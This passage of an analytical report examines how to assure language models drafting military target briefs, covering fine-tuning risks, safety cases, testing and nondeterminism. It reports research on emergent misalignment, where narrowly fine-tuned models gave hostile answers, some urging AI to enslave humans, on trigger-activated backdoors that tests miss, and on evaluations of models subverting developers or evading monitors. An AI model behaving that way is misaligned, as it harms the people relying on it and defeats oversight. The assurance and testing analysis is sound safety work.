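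Fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the model did not mention to the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some answers recommended that AI enslave humans. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small change to a model can be enough, producing the effect with a single very small adapter.

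One of Betley's controls suggests that military data may not have the same effect as insecure code. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Lawful doctrine on the use of force probably resembles those examples more than the ones in which the code was sabotaged. A training set full of careless briefs that present weak evidence as certain is riskier, since Turner and Soligo's group also got the effect from bad medical advice. Once found, this kind of misbehaviour is easier to repair than a backdoor. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples restored a model. But Betley's group also made a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, which ordinary tests would not have detected.

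### Models trained only on vetted data

If fine-tuning can't make up for an untraceable base model, a military could train a new one from scratch. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to study military-exclusive models, including whether they would be more accurate and would protect sensitive intelligence. The clearest benefit would be that investigators could search the training data, as they can with Pythia's. An enemy would also have no public copy to practise attacking, and the data need not include civilians' personal details.

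A model fine-tuned on defence data would still make mistakes, because it would learn by the same statistical method and a vetted report can be out of date. Khlaaf and colleagues also expect it to leak, because people who can query it could still extract training data from its answers or use the answers to train a copy. An isolated network greatly reduces the number of people who could try this, but it doesn't stop an insider. The risk is greater when the training data is secret, because a model trained on several kinds of restricted report might reveal one kind to a user cleared only for the others. Removing the data later may not solve the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues cite work in which attackers reconstructed a record by comparing versions of a model from before and after its owner made it "unlearn" that record, although the work used simple models.

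The Pentagon is discussing a plan that shares some of these risks without the main benefit. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that companies would train copies of their commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres, after trials on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The department would own the data, and the companies' staff would rarely see it. The copies would still be built on base models trained on scraped text, and they would also contain classified information.

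The main obstacle to training a new model from scratch is the amount of data and money it takes. If each of EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records held 1,000 tokens, they would total 1.6 billion tokens, whereas Meta used more than 15 trillion to pretrain Llama 3. Even the 13-billion-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year about 7,200 years to read. A defence ministry would therefore have to approve whole sources and trust them. Training is also expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Smack Technologies, a start-up that wants to build a "frontier lab for national security", had raised $32 million, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026).

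Most such firms have chosen a cheaper course. Sherman Williams, who invests in them, told Defense One that they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" and mostly make open models usable in classified settings. He thinks a model 85 percent as capable as GPT-5 is worth more if it runs where troops have no connection. That is a good argument about availability, but adapting an open model doesn't change the data it was originally trained on. Smack's co-founder, Andrew Markoff, also concedes that "there is no training set for World War Three". He wants experts to supply what manuals lack, and an assessor would have to trace their labour too.

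A narrower model is more realistic. Khlaaf and colleagues note that a model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one. The invented headquarters could train a small image model on vetted photographs to flag signs of a school, such as a playground, and run it beside the language model. The Pentagon's December 2024 testing manual would cover the image model because it would be a supervised system. It would also make different mistakes from the language model, which relies on written reports, so it would be useful as an independent check.

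### What to demand before and after

The buyer and the vendor both have a duty to produce evidence. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should verifiably demonstrate that their use of such tools complies with the law, and that companies should provide the transparency this requires. For the target-brief model, the assessor should start with a written statement of the exact base version, the fine-tuning data, who prepared it, and whether the vendor changed the weights, added an adapter or only configured the product. The headquarters also needs access to the original base model, because it cannot otherwise measure what fine-tuning changed.

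Testers should then give the same unseen sites, reports and fetched documents to three versions: the plain base model, the base model with a carefully written prompt, and the fine-tuned model. Comparing only the plain and fine-tuned versions would credit the training with gains that a better prompt might have produced for nothing. The scoring should follow each site through the versions. Suppose the testers pick 2,000 difficult sites and get these invented results:

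| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 1,945 | 15 |
| **Base model wrong** | 30 | 10 |

The vendor could truthfully report that errors fell from 40 to 25, but 15 of the 25 are new, and the assessor should read every one. If most of them involve former military buildings that are now schools or clinics, the fine-tuning data probably contains old reports, and the model now makes the most serious mistake more often. The number of sites the test needs depends on the error rate the headquarters must rule out.

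Some tests should use reports that don't contain enough information, and testers should count how often each version's output points this out. Others should repeat the developer's original safety tests on the fine-tuned model and include general questions unrelated to targeting, since narrow training can cause faults in other areas. Officers should review incorrect briefs from both versions without knowing which model wrote them, because if they catch fewer of the fine-tuned model's errors, that could cancel its gain in accuracy. The vendor should have to repeat all of these tests whenever it replaces the base model, even if the fine-tuning data stays the same.

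These comparisons will not find a backdoor if the testers do not know its trigger. A good result is therefore no reason for the assessor to remove the separate list of protected sites or the officer's independent source. If the base model with a careful prompt does as well as the fine-tuned one, the headquarters should decline the fine-tuning, because it would add another dataset and another supplier to trace.

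## Turning safety requirements into evidence that can be checked

Testing several versions of a model on unseen sites shows how often each was wrong about those sites. Engineers who verify critical software also want a reason to expect the same results elsewhere. They connect each safety requirement to part of the design, the design to code, and the code to tests, so a reviewer can check any connection they doubt.

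### One requirement of a conventional program

Suppose the invented headquarters commissions a wrapper, the small program that checks each target brief before the officer sees it. The engineers start with hazard analysis. In a fault tree, they begin with the accident, a missile hitting a school, and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it, such as mistyped coordinates and an officer who misses the mistake. In failure modes and effects analysis, they begin with the failure of one part and work forward to its consequences.

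The analysis produces a safety requirement that the wrapper must withhold a brief if the target is within 500 metres of a listed protected site, if the list is more than 24 hours old, or if the two sets of coordinates in the brief disagree. Each condition deals with a branch of the fault tree. The designers write a separate part to check each condition and a last part, a single line of code, that joins the three results with "or".

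Testers write their tests from the requirement, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. The weak version requires only that every line run at least once. Two briefs would achieve that here, one about a listed school and one about a remote ammunition dump. Where a failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, has a stricter requirement. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests for three conditions.

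| Test | Within 500 metres | List too old | Coordinates disagree | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Release |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Withhold |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Withhold |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Withhold |

If the programmer typed "and" instead of the second "or", the wrapper would act on an old list only when the coordinates also disagreed. Tests 1 and 2 would pass, and every line would have run. Tests 3 and 4 would fail and expose the mistake.

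Someone who did not write the program then reviews the requirement, the design, the code, the tests and the links between them. None of this would reveal that a school is missing from the list, because the requirement assumes the list is correct.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Hazard analysis works for language models too. Khlaaf and co-authors from OpenAI published one for code-writing models in 2022. The headquarters can also write a requirement that the model must not describe a protected site as a military target, and count how often the model violates it.

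The chain breaks at the next step, design, because nobody can divide that requirement into smaller ones that together guarantee it. That would require listing every feature of a text that could indicate a building is a school, which nobody can do. One report might mention a playground, and another might mention only that the guards leave at noon with the children. The developer has to rely on training instead.

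The remaining steps are still possible, but they no longer address the hazard. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and mostly multiplies tables of numbers. Engineers can check that it multiplies correctly, but the same code would run a model that writes recipes. A single brief on any subject runs nearly all of the code, so the headquarters could report almost complete coverage after one test without learning anything more about schools. Researchers have tried counting the neurons a test activates instead of the lines it runs, but *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that raising this count did not help testers find faults.

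| Step | The wrapper | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Possible | Possible |
| Safety requirement | Three exact conditions | One sentence whose terms have no exact definition |
| Design | Parts that together meet the requirement | Training examples and raters' scores |
| Code | A line for each decision | Arithmetic that is the same for every task |
| Structural coverage | Four tests exercise each condition | One prompt exercises nearly everything |
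| Independent review | A reviewer can read all of it | A reviewer can read the fine-tuning data and the test results |

The remaining option is to test the model from outside, which has its own statistical difficulties because the same prompt can produce different briefs. The chain breaks in the same place for image recognisers, but the problem is worse for language models because a brief can contain almost anything, while a recogniser that chooses between "tank" and "truck" has only two possible outputs.

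### Who decides how much failure is tolerable

The hypothetical headquarters set its own limit for wrong briefs that get approved. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option* that democratic institutions should set such limits, a view they trace to Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that whether a risk is acceptable depends on public values, and he saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts decided this themselves.

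Starr also described two ways to weigh harm. On the individual scale, each further day of disability counts as worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The societal scale measures the damage to society as a whole, and engineers now express it as the probability of an accident with many deaths. Starr thought that democracies used both scales, while autocracies and military organisations relied too much on the societal one. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life, and a design target of 1 per 100 million.

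Those figures came from an engineer, so the principle must let technologists propose a limit that others adopt. The history also fits civil nuclear power better than weapons. Under the US military's safety standard, defence officials accept the remaining risk, and the public has no direct say in individual decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades. An assessor who must decide sooner can at least record who chose the limit, why, and whether that person also wants the tool.

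They reproduce the safety integrity levels as an example of agreed thresholds. The last column below applies each band to the invented headquarters' 200 briefs a day.

| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Risk reduction factor | Equivalent for 200 briefs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | One every 50 to 500 days |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | One every 5 to 50 days |
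| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | One every 5 days to 2 a day |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 2 to 20 a day |

The last column treats every brief as a demand, but strictly a demand is an occasion when the safety function has to step in. In the example, the safety function is the check that stops wrong briefs, so only a wrong brief is a demand. If the model gets 1 brief in 1,000 wrong, the check must cut errors by a factor of 10 to meet the limit, which puts the check at the bottom of SIL 1. If the model gets 1 in 100 wrong, the factor is 100, where SIL 2 begins. An assessor can therefore use the bands to see how good the check has to be once testers have measured the model's error rate.

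Safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from civil standards, set target failure rates, so the headquarters would need evidence that a language model meets the target. MIL-STD-882E sets no failure rate for software and instead specifies how much analysis and testing it needs. Under that standard, the headquarters would have to analyse the model's design, and at software criticality index 1 its code as well, but the trained weights have neither in the usual sense. It would then have to record the analysis it could not do as a risk.

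### The dispute over two terms

*Safety Co-Option* also accuses AI developers of borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering and changing its meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that an official who reads "safety case" in a vendor's document will assume the term has its defence meaning and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

Engineers set the limit first, and the safety case then argues that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead described a robustness target "set based on a safety case", so the standard depends on the argument that is meant to show the system meets it. According to a forum comparison, *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them "to acceptable levels". Khlaaf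 and Myers West object that the companies give no numbers for such levels and do not define words like "catastrophe" and "autonomously".

They also reject the common complaint that safety cases only confirm what their writers already believe. Engineers address this with defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false, and the writers must answer each one. If the headquarters claims that its officer catches 9 in 10 wrong briefs, a defeater might be that the errors in the trial were obvious.

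The second disputed term is "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which they then remove through training or filters. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the right technique is boundary testing, which tries inputs at the edges of what a system must handle.

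For the target-brief model, a red team might try to trick it into justifying a strike on a hospital. Boundary testers would start from the hazard analysis and test it with a barracks that became a school last month, an intercept with half the words missing, or two contradictory reports. Those tests are much closer to what could go wrong at the headquarters, so the criticism of red-teaming is fair but incomplete. Boundary testing works best when the boundaries are known. Testers can check the wrapper at 499 and 501 metres because its requirement specifies 500. Nobody knows where a language model's behaviour changes, so testers have to search for those points, and red-teamers are practised at that. An assessor should want both, and should not accept red-teaming results in place of tests based on the hazards of the use.

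### What developers and their critics have written

OpenAI's published policy largely supports the charge that companies have used capabilities in place of failure rates. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. At either level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company tracks a risk only if it is "net new", among other criteria. A target brief that mistakes a school for a barracks would probably not count, because armies bombed the wrong buildings long before AI. Company policies of this kind do have some force. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that they set conditions for halting development and deployment.

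*Safety Co-Option* also criticises Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who worked at universities and a policy group, not at AI companies. Their method is closer to traditional engineering than the criticism suggests. They modelled its six steps on failure modes and effects analysis:

1. Define the whole system and where it will operate.
2. Name the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting.
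4. Divide the system into smaller ones.
5. Estimate the risk from each.
6. Estimate the risk from their interactions.

The paper also suggests a threshold, a probability of catastrophe below 0.1 percent over the deployment period, and expects an outside evaluator, such as a regulator, to judge the case. The complaint about missing thresholds is therefore only partly right about this paper.

The problem is that the number depends on how catastrophe is defined. Clymer and colleagues give thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as an example, while MIL-STD-882E counts a single death as catastrophic. The Minab strike, which killed more than 150 people, would be catastrophic under the military standard but would fall well short of their example.

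Clymer and colleagues also expect developers to begin with "inability", an argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction. That makes sense for biological weapons, but it doesn't suit a military buyer in the target-brief example. There the danger is that the model is too weak to recognise a school, so evidence of weakness counts against it. Their second kind of argument, "control", relies on measures outside the model, here the wrapper and the officer. The third, "trustworthiness", would need evidence that the model behaves as intended in a wide range of conditions, including rare inputs that testers never tried. The last, "deference", relies on AI advisers that people have reason to trust, so the buyer would still need evidence that the adviser is trustworthy.

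Safety assurance specialists have reached a similar verdict in a milder tone. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and that engineers build them from the start of development until the system is retired. Safety cases for AI mostly argue at the end that testers found nothing wrong. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that not crashing in tests is one part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document only rubber-stamps a decision. But they think AI researchers' tests could become an important part of a proper safety case, whereas *Safety Co-Option* treats capability evaluations and red-teaming as a weak substitute for established testing.

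Ibrahim Habli, one of those three, had already offered a constructive version with colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The method treats both narrow systems and foundation models as parts of a larger system in a particular context. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that it makes general arguments easier to verify, but criticize it for lacking concrete thresholds and for leaving the acceptable level of risk to "AI advisors". The first criticism seems inconsistent with their own position, because if thresholds have to come from public deliberation, a paper about how to construct the argument is right to leave them out.

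Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research software assurance, give the assessor a more practical answer in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that critical components require near-complete understanding, which is not feasible for machine learning, so engineers should trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that they can verify. The wrapper is one such guard. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards need machine learning themselves to perceive the world. A check for signs of a school in satellite images would be one of those.

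OpenAI has since moved towards the engineers' meaning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after a summer of incidents with its own agents, it argues that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If a new problem undermines the argument, training stops.

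The written dissent serves much the same purpose as a defeater, so the charge that companies have hollowed out the term is weaker against this text than against the policies of 2025. The charge about who decides still holds, because company executives hold the vetoes, although auditors and an oversight committee can examine the documents. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement-learning training and exclude deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they do not cover a headquarters' use of a finished model it has bought. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the full list far ahead of current practice but doubted that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

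By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. Outside assessors are starting to examine parts of the safety argument. Apollo Research, for example, will test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These are specific claims that evidence could refute, which is a real improvement, but all four concern a model that works against OpenAI, and none covers mistakes such as misidentifying a building.

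David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before leaving the company, wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies need to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

### What proofs and a look inside can show

If the break comes at the design stage, two techniques might offer a way around it. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a requirement for every possible input. Interpretability research studies the activity inside a network to learn how it produces its answers.

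Researchers have proved that some small neural networks meet specific safety requirements. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks that advise pilots of unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. For most of these networks, they proved that the network would never rate "clear of conflict" as the best option when another aircraft was directly ahead and closing, within a specified range of conditions. They also found inputs that made some networks violate other requirements. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers as input.

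Proofs about a neural network's behavior get steeply harder as the network grows, and language models have billions of weights. A proof also needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, which faster computers would not provide. The collision-avoidance networks take in distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead and closing" has an exact meaning. A target brief starts from written reports, and nobody has a formula for "the building in this report is a school" that a proof could use.

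Formal proof cannot establish whether a building is an ammunition store, but it can still help with the parts around the model. Engineers could prove that the wrapper withholds every brief that meets any of its three conditions. They can also force each brief into a fixed format in which every factual claim carries the number of a document in the database. The officer can then always open the cited document, although it may not support the claim. A language model can even write a program together with a proof that the program is correct, and a simple checker can confirm the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

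Interpretability can at least reveal when a model's explanation is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. The justification in a target brief may likewise have little to do with why the model called the site military, so an officer who finds the reasoning sound may still not know how the model reached its conclusion.

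One interpretability method gave its developers a satisfying account of a model's behavior for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model was small and is now old, and the tools have since advanced. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of the assessors now working inside OpenAI, where it will use model internals to monitor and debug training runs, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This suggests that developers find the work useful, but finding a fault in a training run is a different task from showing that a finished model has none.

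The headquarters could realistically use interpretability as one more alarm. A probe, a small classifier of the kind Anthropic researchers used to detect planted backdoors, might flag briefs where the model's internal state resembles its state when it guesses. The headquarters would have to measure how many wrong briefs the probe catches, just as it would have to measure how many the officer catches. Clymer and colleagues include formal certification and interpretability among their example arguments, but rate monitoring, reasoning written out in words, and testbeds highest overall.

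### The top of a safety case for the target briefs

The top claim of a safety case has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a general wording, that within its defined scope a system achieves its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. An assessor should replace "unacceptable" with the actual limit and spell out the scope. For the invented headquarters, the claim might be that while staff use one frozen version of the model to draft up to 200 briefs a day from the listed types of report, at most 1 brief in 10,000 is both wrong and approved.

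| | Supporting claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analysis found the main ways a wrong brief could arise and pass review | Fault tree, reviewed by independent analysts and officers | Obtainable |
| 2 | The wrapper withholds every brief that meets any of its three conditions | Requirement, design, code, coverage results or a proof | Obtainable |
| 3 | On a hidden set of realistic reports, the model gets at most 1 brief in 1,000 wrong | Test results for the frozen version | Obtainable |
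| 4 | **The model is wrong no more often in use than it was in the test** | **No design to analyse, no full record of the training data, no way to rule out an unknown trigger** | **Lacks evidence** |
| 5 | The officer catches at least 9 in 10 wrong briefs | Trials with realistic planted errors and a separate source | Obtainable |
| 6 | Nobody changes the model without the headquarters' consent | Contract terms and a copy of the weights, or a vendor's commitment that auditors can check | Obtainable |

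"Obtainable" means the headquarters could collect the evidence, though the results might be bad. Claims 3 to 5 together give the limit without any credit for the wrapper, because the wrapper would let through a school missing from its list. Claim 3 concerns a component, while the top claim concerns the whole system. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) makes the same distinction, treating accuracy as measurable in a component and safety as largely meaningful only for the system.

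*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be. Many authors would leave claim 4 out and go straight from the test to the headquarters, but this rule makes them state and defend it. The matching claim for the wrapper is easy to defend, because a reviewer can read the code, see that only three conditions affect the result, and conclude that four tests represent every brief the program will ever receive. For the model, nobody knows which features of a report matter, so even a large test set represents only the reports that resemble it.

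Claim 4 has many defeaters. The war may move to a region where the reports come through a different translator. An enemy may write a document so that the model misreads it, or know a trigger that someone planted in the training data. Testers can address the change of translator by adding such reports and rerunning the test, but no test can rule out a planted trigger.

The missing evidence could come from the supplier. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a modular approach in which a manufacturer builds its safety case on those of its suppliers. The supplier of the base model could then provide a case that includes its data records, filtering decisions and known weaknesses, and the headquarters could use it to support claim 4. OpenAI's new safety cases address a different subject, the model's misbehaviour during training. *Safety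 cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes cases only for companies that develop frontier systems, not for those that build products on them, so a contractor that fine-tunes the model for the headquarters would have to provide one only if its contract required it.

If no supplier can support claim 4, the headquarters could redesign the process so that the top claim does not depend on it. The case would then have to assume that any brief may be wrong, and the wrapper and the officer together would have to meet the whole limit.

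## Testing a model whose answers vary

The safety case for the invented target briefs relies on a test showing that the model gets at most 1 brief in 1,000 wrong. Four tests were enough for the wrapper because it always treats the same brief the same way. But a language model given the same report twice may call a building a school the first time and a barracks the second. Engineers call this nondeterminism, and it affects how many briefs the testers need and how much confidence a good result justifies.

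### Who runs developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing checks whether a system does what its engineers specified. The office that manages the programme runs these tests, usually with the contractor, while the design can still change. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. Each US military service has its own organisation for operational testing, separate from the programme office. For major weapons, federal law requires operational testing before full production and largely excludes the contractor's staff from the tests.

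In the target-brief example, developmental testers would run the model on sites whose true use they know and count the errors. Operational testers would have officers work full shifts at the screens, with late reports and a growing queue, and count what they approved. The model could do well in the first test even if the headquarters failed the second.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is a small Pentagon office above the military services. It sets test policy, oversees major programmes and advises the council that reviews weapon requirements, according to Military Times (2025). Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter to Secretary Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren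 (2026).

### Why the same report can produce different briefs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish this deliberate randomness, called sampling, from variation that enters elsewhere in the system.

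A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the model has written "the building is a" and is choosing between "school", with a score of 2, and "barracks", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "school" 73 percent of the time and "barracks" 27 percent. At 0.5, the split is 88 to 12. At zero, by convention, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The model continues from whatever it has written, so after "barracks" it will probably go on to explain why the building is a military target.

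Setting the temperature to zero should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying output to changes in batch size. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes. Many engineers blamed graphics chips, which add numbers in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. That explanation is incomplete, according to the same source, because a chip that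 repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer every time.

In the lab's experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, according to course slides from UNC Charlotte. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical. The repeatable version ran about 61.5 percent slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes later work that cut the average slowdown to about 34 percent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as a solvable engineering problem and describes another method that enforces it only for the requests that need it.

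These numerical shifts are usually tiny, but they matter most where the model is undecided. In tests on several kinds of chip, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the invented headquarters, tokens in that middle range would tend to come up at the ambiguous sites, where a careful officer would most want a consistent answer.

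| Cause of variation | Example in the headquarters | Can the headquarters remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software happens to draw "barracks" | Yes, with a temperature of zero or a fixed starting number for the random draws |
| Numerical effects | Other users' requests change the batch | On servers it controls; otherwise only if the vendor offers it |
| Wording | One clerk types "bldg" and another "building" | Partly, with a fixed template, but incoming reports will still vary |
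| Retrieved documents | A new report has entered the database | Yes in a test, by saving the documents; not in live use |
| Updates | The vendor replaces the model or edits its system prompt | Only with a frozen copy or a contract that forbids it |

A buyer of a hosted service has little control over the second and last causes. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a code that helps them notice changes to its system, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Identical open models have also performed differently at different providers, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Having little control over such changes gives the military a practical reason to want a model's weights. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, told DefenseScoop that having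 the weights would let the government do far more than access alone allows. Anthropic told the same reporter that it does not share its weights.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

If the scores were reversed, with "barracks" at 2 and "school" at 1, and the building were a school, the model would be wrong 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at zero. At zero, the model is always right about some sites and always wrong about others, but testers can't tell which are which from the repeatability of its answers.

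Repeatable output is still worth having, because an investigator can rerun the exact request that produced a bad brief, and a tester who sees a changed answer can attribute it to an update instead of chance. But the headquarters also loses a simple warning. Suppose it lets the model draft each brief five times at a temperature of 1, and the model describes a site one way 73 percent of the time and another way 27 percent of the time. All five descriptions of that site will match only about 21 percent of the time, and the officer can look harder whenever the drafts disagree.

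Disagreement between drafts can warn the officer only when the model is uncertain. If an old database record gives the model a 99 percent chance of calling a school a barracks in each draft, all five drafts will agree about 95 percent of the time, and their agreement may reassure the officer.

### The arithmetic of a test without failures

Suppose a model gets a fraction p of briefs wrong. The chance that one brief is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent briefs are all right is (1 − p)^n. Testers want enough briefs that a model as bad as p would get through without an error no more than 5 percent of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solve for n:

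n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 briefs without an error, or 15 days at 200 briefs a day. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes the same 30,000 briefs, or 150 days, that a service record would need. The 95 percent confidence means that a model whose error rate is too high will pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95 percent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

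The headquarters needs one of two tests, depending on what the testers count. If independent analysts establish the truth about every site and count every error the model makes, showing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough, provided the officer catches 9 errors in 10. If the testers assume the officer catches no errors, or count only briefs that were both wrong and approved, they have to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 directly.

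Even with no failures, a trial that fitted the Pentagon's 30-day deployment target could show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 (3 in 6,000 briefs). If a failure means a wrong brief that was approved, that bound is five times the headquarters' limit.

The officer's catch rate needs its own test, and the same formula applies. To show with 95 percent confidence that he misses fewer than 1 in 10 errors, he must catch all 29 of 29 planted errors. Two tests at 95 percent confidence each guarantee only 90 percent confidence in both results together, because either result could be wrong. To reach 95 percent overall, the headquarters could run each test at 97.5 percent, which takes about 3,700 briefs and 36 planted errors.

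A model that only just meets the requirement, with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 briefs without an error. To have an 80 percent chance, it needs a true error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Vendors may reasonably object that the test rejects many adequate models, and testers can respond by running a longer test that allows some errors.

| Errors allowed in the test | Briefs to show 1 in 1,000 | Days | Briefs to show 1 in 10,000 | Days |
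|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15 | 30,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 24 | 47,500 | 238 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 32 | 63,000 | 315 |

The testers have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for 3,000 briefs without an error, find one error, and then extend the test to 4,750 in the hope of finding no more. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 now has nearly an 8 percent chance of passing, because the extension gives it a second way to pass. If the testers stop at 3,000 with one error, they can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

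Testers also cannot fix the error and continue the same count. A new prompt, filter, round of fine-tuning or vendor update makes a different system, so the earlier error-free briefs count only toward the old one.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the briefs are independent. If 3,000 briefs come from 300 source reports, ten from each, and the ten tend to be right or wrong together, the test gives about as much information as 300 independent briefs and can show at best an error rate below 1 in 100. Rerunning one report ten times has the same weakness, because it measures how consistent the model is on that site and gives almost no information about how it will do on others.

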